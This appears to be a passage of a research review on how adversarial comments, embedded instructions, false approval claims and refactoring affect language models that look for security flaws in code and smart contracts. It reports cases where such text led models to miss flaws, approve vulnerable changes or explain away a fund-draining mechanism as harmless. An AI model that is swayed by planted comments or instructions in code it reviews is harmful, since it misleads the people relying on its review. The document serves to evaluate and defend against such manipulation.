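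The misleading version is the closest to a test of false statements alone. In one example, a comment describes a query as parameterized, meaning that the program sends the user's input separately from the database command, when in fact it pastes the input into the command. These are the detection rates for the commercial models:

| Model | Bare | Accurate | Neutral | Misleading | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
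| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.0% | 96.0% | 95.0% | 94.0% | 94.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93.0% | 94.0% | 94.0% | 92.0% | 91.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.9% | 93.0% | 92.0% | 91.0% | 91.9% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 89.0% | 92.0% | 91.0% | 87.0% | 93.0% |
| Perplexity Sonar Pro | 96.1% | 96.0% | 95.0% | 92.0% | 92.0% |

All five models did slightly worse with misleading comments than with none. If the comments had no effect, five changes in the same direction would happen about one time in 16, so this is only weak evidence of a small effect. Thornton reports no paired test for this version. Accurate comments also made little difference, even though they revealed the answer. The models were already finding most of the flaws, which left little room for improvement.

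### The paired comparison

For the adversarial version, Thornton compared each model's answers on the same samples with and without the comments. Only samples where the result changed are informative. Let *b* be the number of flaws the model found in the bare code but missed with the comments, and *c* the number it missed in the bare code but found with them. If the comments have no effect, each change is equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. For DeepSeek Chat, *b* = 1 and *c* = 5, and the chance of a split at least this uneven in six tosses is

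2 × (1 + 6) / 2⁶ = 0.219.

This is McNemar's exact test. None of the eight models came close to the usual threshold of 0.05.

| Model | Flaws lost (*b*) | Flaws gained (*c*) | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | 0 | 1.000 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3 | 2 | 1.000 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4 | 4 | 1.000 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 1 | 5 | 0.219 |
| Perplexity Sonar Pro | 5 | 2 | 0.453 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 12 | 11 | 1.000 |
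| Qwen 2.5 72B | 10 | 12 | 0.832 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B | 12 | 17 | 0.458 |

The test can easily miss a small effect in a single model, since even five losses and no gains would give *p* = 0.063. The totals are more convincing. Across 773 pairs, the models lost 48 detections and gained 53, a net improvement of 0.6 percentage points. If the pairs were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from a loss of about 2 points to a gain of about 3. The true interval is probably somewhat wider because all the models saw the same samples, but a large average effect on this benchmark is unlikely.

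The average effect can be small because large effects in opposite directions cancel out. Each of the three open-weight models changed its result on 22 to 29 samples. The comments may have helped with some samples and hurt with others, or the models may have answered differently the second time regardless of the comments. Thornton argues that repeated runs would give nearly the same results at the low temperature used, but did not test this.

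The type of flaw affected detection much more than the comments did. When the code had no comments, four of the five commercial models missed a flaw that leaks a secret through the time a login check takes, and three missed a race condition, where something changes between a check and the action that depends on it.

### An improvement that was mostly selection

Comments that used authority spoofing, attention dilution or technical deception seemed to help the models find flaws. GPT-5.2 found 93.0% of the flaws in code without comments but 100% when any one of the three kinds was added. Mentions of security reviews and standards may have made the models more alert.

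But Thornton had added these comments only to the first 30 samples, which were easier and included no Java, the language in which the models found the fewest flaws. GPT-5.2 also scored 100% on the bare versions of the same 30 samples. Four of the five commercial models scored 5.0 to 8.1 points higher on this bare subset than on the full bare set, and Thornton concludes that this selection bias explains most of the apparent improvement.

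The same problem weakens Thornton's conclusion that sophisticated comments are no more effective than simple ones. Three models found every flaw in the bare subset, so their scores could only fall, and each missed sample would lower a score by only 3.3 points. Thornton therefore tested the most elaborate comments only on the code whose flaws the models were most likely to find.

### Removing the comments

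An obvious defence against false comments is to delete all comments before the review. Thornton advises against this because it hurt "weaker models", but the evidence comes mainly from DeepSeek Chat. Its detection rate fell from 93.0% with adversarial comments to 89.0% without them, the same as its score on bare code. This is the same four-point difference that the paired test could not distinguish from chance. It would also be odd if deleting false comments deprived a model of helpful context.

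With the comments deleted, Sonar Pro lost one point, while Opus rose from 94.0% to 96.9% and GPT-5.2 from 91.9% to 95.9%. Deleting the comments restores the bare version of each sample, so Opus and GPT-5.2 should match their bare scores of 95.0% and 93.0%. They probably scored higher because Thornton's tests of defences pooled several adversarial versions, some of which exist only for the easier samples.

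Comments can help models a great deal when they reveal the flaw. Rahman, Sakib and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Validators for Cross-Chain Bridges*, planted four flaws in software that moves assets between blockchains. Five open-weight models, one of them at two settings, correctly identified the planted flaw in 24% of runs without comments and in 60% with the original comments. The improvement came where the comments gave clues to the flaw. For a flaw that no comment described, correct answers out of 600 fell from 30 without comments to 20 with them. A benchmark builder who leaves clues like these in the comments of the clean version will overestimate how well models read code.

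Thornton got the best results, 96.9% overall, by giving the models the findings of static analysis tools to verify. This test favoured the tools because they could detect every flaw in the benchmark, and the benchmark contained no safe code on which a wrong finding could have misled a model.

### The cheapest perturbation to validate

Comments do not execute, so if the builder changes nothing else, an input that triggered the vulnerability will still trigger it. A script can confirm that nothing else changed by deleting the comments from both versions and checking that the remaining code is identical. This takes a fraction of a second and needs no tests, working build or proof-of-concept input. By comparison, Li and colleagues had to read 6,780 rewritten files, and Mahmud and colleagues relied on about 43,000 tests.

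Thornton's threat model also covers docstrings, which are descriptions at the start of a Python function that the program can read while it runs. Added lines move the code below them, so a benchmark that records the line number of a flaw has to update that number.

A language model that writes the comments might also change the code. Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, asked a model to add false descriptions to short programs. They compiled the resulting programs, and three of them independently checked that the model had not changed what the programs did.

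This guarantee covers the program's behaviour but not always the correct answer. Suppose a comment claims that another system filters all input before it reaches the function. If that were true, an attacker might be unable to exploit the flaw. Thornton still labels the code as vulnerable in the ground truth. That is reasonable for a reviewer who cannot confirm the claim, but the label then depends on a rule about what counts as evidence.

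### Smart contracts that models explained away

A smart contract's developer may publish only its bytecode, the compiled instructions that the blockchain runs. Schefold, who works for a German state police force, tested whether investigators could rely on language models to read it, using 13 contracts built for the study. Eleven contain a drain, a mechanism that lets a privileged person take the deposited funds, and nine of those are also designed to mislead the analyst. The other two are harmless. Twenty-two models analysed each contract with six different prompts, five times per prompt, and gave 8,528 usable answers.

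The models detected the drain in 41.0% of runs without deception and in 21.0% with it, a drop of 20 points (95% confidence interval 17.2 to 22.8).

| Contracts with a drain | Number | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Honest, with descriptive text | 1 | 49.8% |
| Honest, with descriptive text removed | 1 | 32.1% |
| Misleading text | 2 | 37.7% |
| Embedded instructions | 2 | 29.3% |
| Deceptive structure | 5 | 11.1% |

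Most of the drop comes from the five contracts whose structure hides the drain, a technique closer to obfuscation than to false comments. Without those five, the deceptive contracts average 33.5%, only 7.5 points below the honest ones.

That comparison misses the most interesting failure, in which a model describes the drain correctly but calls it harmless. Schefold counted these answers as detections and calls them rationalizations. They were most common for a contract whose false documentation, including a fake audit, presented the drain as routine accounting. Models described this drain in 326 of 660 runs but called it harmless in 205 of those, so they raised a correct alarm in 121.

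The false documentation also drew some models' attention to the drain, though it gave others a reason to excuse it. The detection rate was 49.4%, compared with 3.5% in a similar contract without the documentation. Even the share of correct alarms was higher, at about 18% compared with 3%, mainly because of Anthropic's models and GPT-5.2.

The number of rationalizations is uncertain because the language models that graded the answers disagreed. The main grader identified only 84 of the 205, and the other 121 come from a rule that let a second model overrule it in certain cases. Schefold chose the second model because it recognised most of the rationalizations in 50 hand-labelled answers, but there were only seven to recognise. Depending on the grader, models explained away the drain in 13% to 31% of runs on this contract.

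A rationalization could do more harm than a miss, since an investigator who reads it would believe that the model had examined the mechanism and found it safe. Keyword scoring like Thornton's would probably count it as a detection, because the answer names the right mechanism. Thornton's near-zero result may therefore hide some cases where a model mentioned the flaw but accepted the excuse.

Models detected the drain in the honest contract 49.8% of the time, but detected the same drain only 29.3% of the time in the two contracts with embedded instructions. In 292 of the 656 misses, the model quoted the embedded text or identified it as an instruction. Warning models in the prompt to ignore such instructions changed detection across the deceptive contracts by at most about one percentage point. In Thornton's experiment, telling the commercial models to distrust comments reduced their lost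 detections from 14 to 4, although these numbers are small.

Schefold also gave eight models the source code of eight contracts. Detection of the drains rose from 41.7% to 97.9%, and the models found the drain with the false documentation in all 40 runs, though they understated its seriousness in five of them. This supports Schefold's explanation of the conflict with Thornton's result. A model that can read the source can compare a claim with the code, whereas in bytecode little besides the embedded text is easy to read.

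### Claims that a reviewer cannot check

A reviewer can check some claims in comments by reading the code, such as that a query is parameterized, but not others, such as that a colleague approved it last week.

In *SEVRA-BENCH*, Melo, Fogliato and colleagues (2026) tested this difference with pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code. Each change brought back a known vulnerability, and they presented it with up to 15 descriptions. Eight review agents could inspect the code before deciding whether to approve it. Claims about outside evidence, such as an earlier approval, misled the agents more often than claims they could check against the change itself. When a description falsely claimed earlier approval, the weaker agents rejected fewer than 35% of the changes. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 rejected most changes under every description.

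Thornton's adversarial comments also included claims that nobody could check from the code, but the comments had little effect. The prompts may explain the difference, since Thornton asked for a security review and Melo and colleagues did not mention security. Melo and colleagues also kept only changes that at least one of two weaker agents had wrongly approved, which made the benchmark harder and lowered those two agents' scores in particular.

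A false assurance has more influence when it comes from the person asking for the review. Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agrees Too Much*, put such an assurance in the prompt and tested six models on 247 vulnerable files and 250 patched ones. GPT-4o-mini's detection rate fell from 97.2% to 3.6%, while Claude Opus 4.5's fell from 95.7% to 88.8%.

With a neutral prompt, GPT-4o-mini had also flagged 96.8% of the patched files, so even without the assurance it could barely tell them from the vulnerable ones. The assurance changed its usual answer from "vulnerable" to "safe". Moon and colleagues found a similar shift in older models that judged whether programs were correct. When they added the comment "correct code" to Python programs, GPT-4o accepted more of the correct ones (92.2%, up from 84.7%) but rejected fewer of the incorrect ones (51.0%, down from 63.1%).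 Thornton's benchmark has no safe code, so it can't show whether comments caused this kind of shift.

### Fixed and adapted comments

Thornton wrote the comments in advance and did not revise them in response to the models' answers. Someone trying to get a flaw past a particular reviewer could make such revisions, so a test with fixed comments gives only a lower bound on how easily comments can mislead a model.

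Let *m*(*i*, *k*) be the probability that the model misses the flaw in sample *i* when the code carries comment *k*. A fixed test puts one comment, *k*<sub>*i*</sub>, on each sample and estimates the average of *m*(*i*, *k*<sub>*i*</sub>). The worst case is the average when each sample carries whichever possible comment makes *m*(*i*, *k*) largest. For every sample, this largest value is at least *m*(*i*, *k*<sub>*i*</sub>), so the worst case cannot be lower than the average that the fixed test estimates.

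The two can differ widely even when the fixed comments have no average effect. Gemini 2.5 Pro missed eight flaws in bare code and eight with adversarial comments, but it missed only four of them in both conditions. Counting the worse result for each sample gives 12 misses. Some of the extra misses are probably due to chance, because taking the worse of two variable results tends to increase the count. Repeated runs would show how many.

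Wu and Nita-Rotaru (2026), in *ALIBI*, found that detectors were much less robust to comments adapted to them than to fixed ones.

Schefold's contracts fall between the two. Schefold developed them against Claude Opus, using what Opus had detected in earlier versions, and then kept them unchanged for the experiment. Opus still detected more of the deceptive drains than any other model, about 76% with extended reasoning. Schefold did not adapt the contracts to the other 21 models, which might do even worse on contracts designed around their own weaknesses.

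The lower bound applies to deliberate deception. In everyday code, most comments are honest, and the commercial models Thornton tested found about as many flaws when comments were neutral or accurate as when there were none.

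## Ordinary refactoring compared with synthetic perturbation

Researchers made almost every perturbation described so far to test or mislead a model. But developers also routinely refactor working code, which means rewriting it, for instance to remove repetition or make it faster. *Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis* (Zhu, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) tested how such changes affect agents that look for vulnerabilities. In results from October 2026, revised in November, nine combinations of model and scaffold succeeded 32.8% of the time on the original code, 26.9% after synthetic changes such as renaming, and 19.1% after changes modelled on real development. The experiment seems to have used only ten tasks, so the drop is probably real but its size is uncertain.

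### One commit to the next

A vulnerability can survive many commits (recorded changes to a project's code) before anyone notices it. Zhu and colleagues took projects in which an agent had already found a vulnerability. They gave the agent the versions just before and after the one it had searched, having confirmed that each contained the same flaw. GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's Codex, often found the flaw in one commit and missed it in the next.

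One example comes from Mongoose, a networking library. A commit moved two steps, copying some data and transmitting it, into a helper function called `tx_payload`. In simplified form, with the other names invented, the change looks like this:

```c
// before
void send_reply(struct conn *c) {
    copy(c->out, c->data);
    transmit(c->out);
}

// after
void send_reply(struct conn *c) {
    tx_payload(c);
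}

// in another file
void tx_payload(struct conn *c) {
    copy(c->out, c->data);
    transmit(c->out);
}
```

The agent found the vulnerability in the earlier version, but in the later one it followed a false lead until its budget ran out. Zhu and colleagues think that splitting the two calls between files made it harder for the agent to connect them.

That is plausible, but chance could also explain the failure, because their chart shows only one result per commit. If an agent solves a task with probability *p* on each run, two runs on identical code give different results with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is 48% when *p* = 0.6. Agents can be this inconsistent. In *Antaeus* (2026), which presents a tool for finding logic flaws, the general agents used for comparison found a confirmed vulnerability in fewer than 60% of repeated runs on average.

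Each series starts from a version the agent had solved, so the agent would tend to do worse on neighbouring versions even if they were no harder. The main experiment is more informative because it repeats each run.

### How the refactorings were chosen and applied

Zhu and colleagues started with CommitPackFT, a public collection of about 700,000 commits, and kept 2,047 that changed at least ten lines of C or C++. A language model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, described up to three changes in each commit without mentioning the project's own names. The researchers grouped similar descriptions, removed superficial edits such as renaming, and arrived at 48 kinds of change. They tested the 21 most common, which cover 84% of the commits:

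- Eleven change the code's structure, for example by moving repeated statements into a helper or replacing a chain of conditions with a lookup table.
- Six are meant to make the code more robust, for example by checking the value a function returns.
- Four are meant to make it faster, for example by moving a calculation out of a loop when its result never changes.

DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash then applied each kind of change to the test projects without knowing where the vulnerability was. Zhu and colleagues ran the projects' tests and replayed the known proof-of-concept input on each variant. For comparison, they used six synthetic transformations common in earlier studies: renaming, reformatting, deleting comments, inserting inert code, turning `if` statements into `switch` statements, and turning loops into recursion.

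The tasks come from *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 1,507 real vulnerabilities in 188 open-source projects. An agent has to write a proof-of-concept input, which the benchmark runs on the program's unpatched and patched versions with sanitizers, tools that stop a program when it misuses memory. The agent succeeds only if the input crashes the unpatched version and not the patched one. This shows that the input triggers the flaw that the patch fixed.

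CyberGym is usually run at level 1, where the agent also gets a written description of the flaw. The best level 1 score rose from about 20% in 2025 to 83.1% in April 2026, according to depthfirst's *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1*. Zhu and colleagues used level 0, which gives no description, and limited each run to $2 or 100 steps. These conditions partly explain why even their best agent solved fewer than two thirds of the original tasks.

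### Results by kind of change

| | Original | Synthetic | Natural | Three refactorings combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of nine combinations | 32.8% | 26.9% | 19.1% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex | 63.3% | 45.0% | 36.8% | 20.0% |

All nine combinations did worse on the natural variants than on the synthetic ones. However, the synthetic average hides large differences. An earlier version of the paper, which gave that average as 49.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex, lists each result:

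| Synthetic transformation | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None (original code) | 63.3% |
| Reformatting | 66.7% |
| `if` to `switch` | 65.0% |
| Comments deleted | 58.3% |
| Inert code | 53.3% |
| Loops to recursion | 31.6% |
| Renaming | 23.3% |

Three of the six synthetic changes had little effect, while renaming did more harm than any of the 21 refactorings. The finding that natural changes do more harm than synthetic ones therefore depends on which synthetic changes are averaged. Leaving out reformatting and comment deletion would have narrowed the gap.

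The effect of renaming is also far larger than the 0.7 points Honarvar and colleagues found in short puzzles. One likely reason is that an agent relies on names to decide where to look when it searches a large project without a description of the flaw. Zhu and colleagues also mention confusing variable names, which could do more harm than meaningless ones.

A few refactorings seemed to help some models. In the earlier version, which covers six combinations, adding locks around shared data raised Claude Sonnet 5's success rate from 16.7% to 26.7% and Claude Opus 5's from 26.7% to 30.0%. The same change lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's rate from 63.3% to 30.0%. Three other refactorings raised GLM-5.3's rate from 10.0% to between 13.3% and 16.7%.

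### How many tasks?

Zhu and colleagues do not state how many tasks they used in the main experiment. They describe a pool of 186, one from each of 186 projects, but the results cannot come from all of them. Most of the success rates are multiples of 1/30, or 3.3 percentage points, which implies ten tasks with three runs each. The same arithmetic works in two smaller experiments where they do give the number of tasks, with rates in multiples of 1/24 for eight tasks and 1/12 for four. The count of ten is an inference, and a few figures, such as a rate of 58.3% at the highest reasoning effort, do not fit it.

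If it is right, Opus went from eight successes in 30 runs to nine, and Sonnet from five to eight. Either difference could easily be due to chance.

The success rates themselves are also imprecise. Three runs of one task are not three independent tests, because an agent that solves a task once is more likely to solve it again. If *ρ* is the correlation between runs of the same task, the standard error of a success rate *p* is roughly

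√( *p*(1 − *p*)(1 + 2*ρ*) / 30 ).

For the original rate of 63.3%, this is 9 points if the runs are unrelated (*ρ* = 0) and 15 points if each task is either always solved or never solved (*ρ* = 1). Even these figures may be too small, since Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) found in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that standard methods usually understate uncertainty on small benchmarks.

Testing 21 variants of each task does not solve the problem. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured how much a model's score on 100 maths problems varied with the choice of problems. The standard deviation was 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 different templates, and 9.2 points when they were ten variants of each of ten templates. Zhu and colleagues' design is closer to the second case.

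The drop is more certain than either rate alone, because the agents attempted the same tasks before and after the rewriting. Zhu and colleagues put the average drop for natural changes at 13.7 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.5 to 19.3. Their test compares the drops in the nine combinations with what would happen if each were equally likely to be a rise or a fall. There are 2⁹ = 512 possible patterns of signs, and only the two in which all nine agree are as extreme as the result, so

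*p* = 2/512 = 0.004.

This is good evidence that another agent would also do worse on these tasks, but little evidence about other tasks, because all nine combinations used the same few projects. A rewrite that happened to make one project unusually hard could lower all nine scores.

There was also a risk of selection. Zhu and colleagues had chosen tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol could solve in their original form, which might favour the original code. They therefore repeated the experiment with three combinations on eight tasks drawn at random from the pool of 186:

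| Combination | Original | Natural changes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex | 66.7% | 36.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash with DeepSeek Harness | 20.8% | 9.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 with Claude Code | 8.3% | 2.6% |

The relative drops are at least as large, so selection probably does not explain the main result. This second set is the best evidence that the effect extends beyond the first ten tasks, though Opus solved the original code in only two of 24 runs.

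The data are too limited to rank the refactorings. The difference between 30% and 40% is only three runs. For five of the 21 refactorings, the rates are multiples of 1/27, 1/24 or 1/18, apparently because results were missing for some tasks. Those five include the three with the largest average relative drops: replacing manual memory management with automatic management, replacing fixed buffers with containers, and moving shared code into a base class. If the missing tasks were easy, the rates would have fallen even if the refactorings had no effect.

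### Budget, reasoning effort and scaffold

Zhu and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex at larger budgets, using the six refactorings that had harmed it most, two from each group. On the original code, the success rate stopped rising at $2 per run. On the refactored variants, it rose from about 30% at $2 to 41.7% at $4, then levelled off. At $8, the variants were still 19.8 points behind. Zhu and colleagues correctly conclude that more computation does not eliminate the gap, but it did narrow the gap by about 40%. Results at $2 alone therefore overstate how much the refactorings limit what the agent can do.

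More reasoning helped mainly on the original code. With the budget fixed at $2, the success rate on it rose from 20.0% without reasoning to 63.3% at high effort, then fell to 58.3% at maximum effort, probably because the reasoning used up too much of the budget. On the variants, the highest success rate was 33.2%, at maximum effort.

The gap stayed between 32.8 and 34.8 points with up to nine runs of each task. This suggests that the agent's randomness did not cause it, but extra runs of the same tasks cannot show whether other tasks would give the same result.

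The effect of the scaffold is unclear because each model ran in only one, so differences between scaffolds may come from the models. In the six model-scaffold combinations with detailed results, success rates fell by an average of 40.7% of their original value in Codex, 34.0% in Claude Code and 33.9% in DeepSeek Harness. The two models in Codex also had the highest original scores. The refactorings did not change the ranking of the six combinations.

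### Wrong inputs and exhausted budgets

In about 80% of the failures, the agent submitted a proof-of-concept input that did not trigger the vulnerability. In the other 20%, it ran out of budget, as in the Mongoose example. Running out of budget also accounted for almost all the failures in Honarvar and colleagues' puzzles.

These percentages come from 109 failed runs on six tasks, which Zhu and colleagues selected because GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the original version of each but failed on most of the variants. Failed runs averaged fewer tokens than successful ones (7,091 compared with 8,685). The researchers take this as a sign that the agent gave up early, but they had only six successful runs for comparison.

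The agents' instructions may explain much of the pattern. The November version of the paper gives a prompt that tells agents to read the source code only, and not to build or run the project. An agent following it cannot check whether its input works, so it may stop with a wrong one before its budget runs out, which would also explain why larger budgets stopped helping. The earlier version of Zhu and colleagues' paper said the experiment used CyberGym's own prompt, which follows the benchmark's normal practice of letting an agent submit an input, see the result and try again. If the November account is correct, the experiment measures how well agents can predict a program's behaviour from its text, and agents that can run the code might lose less performance.

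### Changes in either direction

If a refactoring makes a vulnerability harder to find, the opposite refactoring should often make one easier to find. Zhu and colleagues tested this on four tasks by applying the opposite of four refactorings to the original code. GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex succeeded in 50.0% of runs on the original versions.

| Refactoring | As usual | In reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Move shared code into a helper | 41.7% | 8.3% |
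| Replace nested conditions with early exits | 25.0% | 16.7% |
| Add branches for different platforms or versions | 25.0% | 0.0% |
| Move a fixed calculation out of a loop | 16.7% | 33.3% |

Success fell in both directions every time. Each figure is based on only 12 runs, but the pattern suggests that changing the original code at all may matter more than how it is changed.

The results for combined refactorings support the same conclusion. Applied one at a time, three refactorings lowered success from 63.3% to an average of 34.4%. Pairs lowered it to 26.7%, and all three together lowered it to 20.0%. The first change thus lowered success by about 29 points, the second by about 8 more and the third by about 7 more. If each had removed the same share of successes in combination as it did alone, the rate with all three would have been about 10%. In Honarvar and colleagues' puzzles, by contrast,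 combined insertions did more harm than expected from their separate effects.

One possible explanation is that the models remember these public projects from training, as Chen and colleagues found for SWE-bench, so any substantial rewrite makes the code less familiar. Another is that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's rewriting made the code harder to follow regardless of its instructions. Applying the same refactorings to projects the models had never seen would help distinguish between these explanations.

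### Are natural variants a fairer test?

Zhu and colleagues propose their refactorings as a way to slow down attackers' agents. The refactorings are also useful for measurement because the variants resemble code that an agent might have to review. A model could do badly on the unrealistic nested loops in Honarvar and colleagues' puzzles and still be useful, but missing a flaw because someone moved two lines into a helper function is a more serious failure. A benchmark also uses only one version of a project, and a score that depends on how that version's code is arranged is a poor guide to performance on the next version.

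There is evidence that artificial variants can distort results. Le-Cong, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Neural Program Repair with Natural Robustness Testing*, asked ten developers to judge 1,098 standard rewrites of buggy Java code. A rewrite counted as unnatural if it made the code less readable or broke its conventions. Five developers saw each rewrite, and at least four of them judged it natural in about 59% of cases and unnatural in about 19%; they were divided on the rest. Le-Cong and colleagues also tested seven automatic repair tools, some of them now old, and found that excluding the unnatural rewrites changed how the tools compared on robustness.

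By that standard, though, a rewrite is not natural just because developers often make that kind of change. Turning a `for` loop into a `while` loop can look fine in one function and awkward in another. Nobody rated Zhu and colleagues' variants in this way, and many are much larger than an ordinary commit. The commits that Zhu and colleagues learned from each changed a single file. Their variants for moving shared code into helpers changed a median of 1,878 lines in six files, and those for a kind of renaming that keeps the old names as aliases changed 7,215 lines in about 100 files. The size of a change had little relation to how much harm it did, but a rewrite of thousands of lines by a language model is natural only in a loose sense.

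Natural changes are also less likely to preserve behaviour exactly. In one variant of the compression library c-blosc2, a missing compressor name now selects a default instead of causing a crash. Zhu and colleagues accept this change because it does not affect their proof-of-concept input. Other refactorings add checks before memory operations or replace fixed buffers. These changes could block some inputs that used to trigger the flaw, even if the recorded input still works. The task would then be harder because fewer inputs trigger the flaw, so a lower score would not show that the code's appearance had confused the agent.

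Synthetic changes are better for finding out why a model fails. If renaming lowers a score, the model was probably relying on names. A refactoring may change names, file boundaries and the order of steps at once, which makes the cause harder to identify. Zhu and colleagues also let GPT-5.6 Sol rewrite the variants before looking for the flaw. When they told it which change had been made, it recovered 25.9 points on synthetic variants but only 3.5 on natural ones. It could often repair damage to names or loops, so this kind of test can distinguish difficulties that the model can remove by rewriting the code from those that remain.

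Real commits are the most natural variants. No language model has to write them, and replaying a known input can show which ones still have the vulnerability. Running agents repeatedly on each commit, across many projects, would show whether agents are as sensitive to ordinary development as the Mongoose example suggests.

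## Checking that the vulnerability survives

A variant can pass all of a project's tests and still be useless for a security benchmark, because the rewrite may have removed the vulnerability that the label records. *RUSTMIZAN* (2026) argues that vulnerability benchmarks are harder to perturb than other coding benchmarks because a rewrite can change the ground truth. The paper's tool updates a benchmark's labels to match the rewritten code, but it cannot confirm that the vulnerability still works. Confirming that requires running an input that triggers it.

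### Why ordinary tests are not enough

Ullah and colleagues' example function writes past the end of its buffer when a user enters 31 ampersands. If a rewrite replaces the fixed buffer with one that grows as needed, the flaw is gone, but the function still returns the same result for ordinary text and so passes its tests. Tests seldom include an input that triggers a vulnerability, because the developers would then probably have noticed the flaw and fixed it.

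Let *T* be the set of inputs that trigger the flaw in the clean version, and *T′* the set that trigger it in the variant. The inputs in a project's tests normally have nothing in common with *T*, so passing those tests reveals almost nothing about *T′*. A rewrite can go wrong in at least four ways:

- It removes the flaw, which leaves *T′* empty.
- It makes the flaw unreachable, for example by adding a length check earlier in the program. *T′* is again empty, although the faulty line is still there.
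- It moves the flaw to another line or function. *T′* is the same as *T*, but the recorded location is wrong.
- It adds another flaw. A model that reports the new one is right, but the benchmark marks it wrong.

### Keeping the labels correct

Rust's compiler rules out most memory errors, but programmers can bypass some of its checks in code marked `unsafe`. The benchmark covers 42 known memory flaws in 25 Rust packages. For many of these flaws, the researchers made smaller programs by hand that contain only the vulnerable file or function and whatever it needs to compile. The benchmark has 173 programs in total, 95 vulnerable and 78 patched. A model must classify each program as vulnerable or not, identify the type of weakness, and list the vulnerable functions and lines.

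Even a harmless rewrite can make these labels incorrect by shifting line numbers or renaming the function that contains the flaw. The tool handles each kind of rewrite differently.

Before it reformats or inserts code, it places a unique comment above each vulnerable line. In simplified form:

```rust
pub fn read_byte(buf: &[u8], idx: usize) -> u8 {
    // MARKER: vulnerable line 1
    unsafe { *buf.get_unchecked(idx) }
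}
```

This function never checks that `idx` lies inside the buffer. The marker moves with the line below it, so the tool can record the new line number after the rewrite and then delete the marker.

Markers do not work for structural changes, such as turning a `for` loop into a `while` loop, because the parsing library discards comments. The tool instead searches the new file for the exact text of the vulnerable line. If that text occurs more than once, the tool leaves the file unchanged and transforms the rest of the package. This happened in 29 of the 173 programs.

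The tool renames identifiers using rust-analyzer, which finds every use of a name across a project. The tool keeps a list of old and new names and uses it to update the labels. If a variant does not compile, or its labels no longer match, the tool restores the original.

The rewriting does not use a language model, which avoids the kinds of error that GPT-4o may have made in Li and colleagues' study. The researchers tested 17 of the transformations on four packages from outside the benchmark. Of the 68 combinations of transformation and package, seven failed to compile, and the other 61 passed every test in 27,896 test runs.

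These results are good evidence that the 17 rules preserve ordinary behaviour, but weak evidence about the 42 flaws, since none of the four packages is in the benchmark. The 17 rules also don't include renaming variables and functions or inserting comments and code.

One of the rules could remove a memory flaw. When a Rust `for` loop ends, the program immediately discards the loop's iterator, the object that supplies its values. In *RUSTMIZAN*'s example of the rewritten loop, a named variable holds the iterator, so it can last until the end of the surrounding block. Most programs would behave the same. But some flaws occur when a program uses memory it has already released. If the iterator owned that memory, the rewritten program would release it later, possibly after its last use, and the flaw would then not occur.

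The researchers do not report triggering any of the flaws after a rewrite. Most of the packages are libraries with no input of their own, so someone would have to write a small program for each one that calls the faulty function in a way that triggers the flaw.

### Results on the Rust programs

The researchers tested four models as agents that could read, compile and run the code. The agents used little or no reasoning and analysed each program once. Line F1 measures how closely the lines a model lists match the recorded ones, on a scale from 0 to 100.

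| Model | Detection accuracy, clean | Line F1, clean | Neutral changes | Rust-specific changes | Misleading changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.7% | 23.2 | 19.7 | 24.0 | 12.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 64.2% | 17.5 | 16.4 | 15.5 | 14.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.2% | 23.1 | 20.7 | 22.2 | 19.7 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 56.1% | 20.2 | 25.2 | 19.6 | 14.7 |

A model that always answered "vulnerable" would have a detection accuracy of 54.9%. The models differ less in accuracy than the table suggests, because the benchmark counts a program as wrong when the model gives no valid answer file. This happened for 20 programs with Gemini and 17 with Qwen. If those programs were excluded, all four models would score between 62% and 65%.

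Neutral changes, such as rewritten loops and meaningless names, lowered line F1 by 0.5 points on average, well within the range of chance. Misleading changes combine false comments, reassuring names such as `safe_fn_1`, and inserted blocks of code. They lowered line F1 by 5.6 points, or 27% of the original score, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.3 to 9.9 points. Nearly half of the total drop came from Claude.

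Program size had a larger effect than any of the changes. Line F1 was 25 to 41 on single functions and 11 to 18 on whole packages, although the two groups do not contain exactly the same flaws. All four models are now out of date. Claude Opus 5 scored a line F1 of about 40 on the clean vulnerable programs, compared with 24 to 30 for the older models, but the researchers did not test it on the variants.

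### Benchmarks that models have memorised

Researchers also rewrite benchmarks because models may have seen the originals in training. An earlier method for this is the subject of Rao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *CODEMORPH*. They define a semantics-preserving transformation much as Mahmud and colleagues do, but allow the new program *P′* to take extra parameters *e* that never affect its output:

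*f*<sub>*P*</sub>(*x*) = *f*<sub>*P′*</sub>(*x*, *e*) for every input *x*

The researchers tested StarCoder, an open model with published training data, on 100 files it was known to have trained on, divided into five groups by language. A GPT-4 model rewrote each file in up to 15 rounds. It drew on 26 transformations, and the method favoured those that made the text least like the original. StarCoder then had to fill in one, three or five missing lines. Its accuracy was on average 24.7 percentage points lower on the rewritten files than on the originals. For single lines of Python, it fell from 80% to 35%.

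The size of the drop depended on how Rao and colleagues chose the transformations. For Python and Go, choosing them at random lowered accuracy by 11.7 points, compared with 26.7 points when selecting for dissimilar text. They did not apply the same rewriting to files that StarCoder had never seen, so some of the drop may come from the rewritten code being harder.

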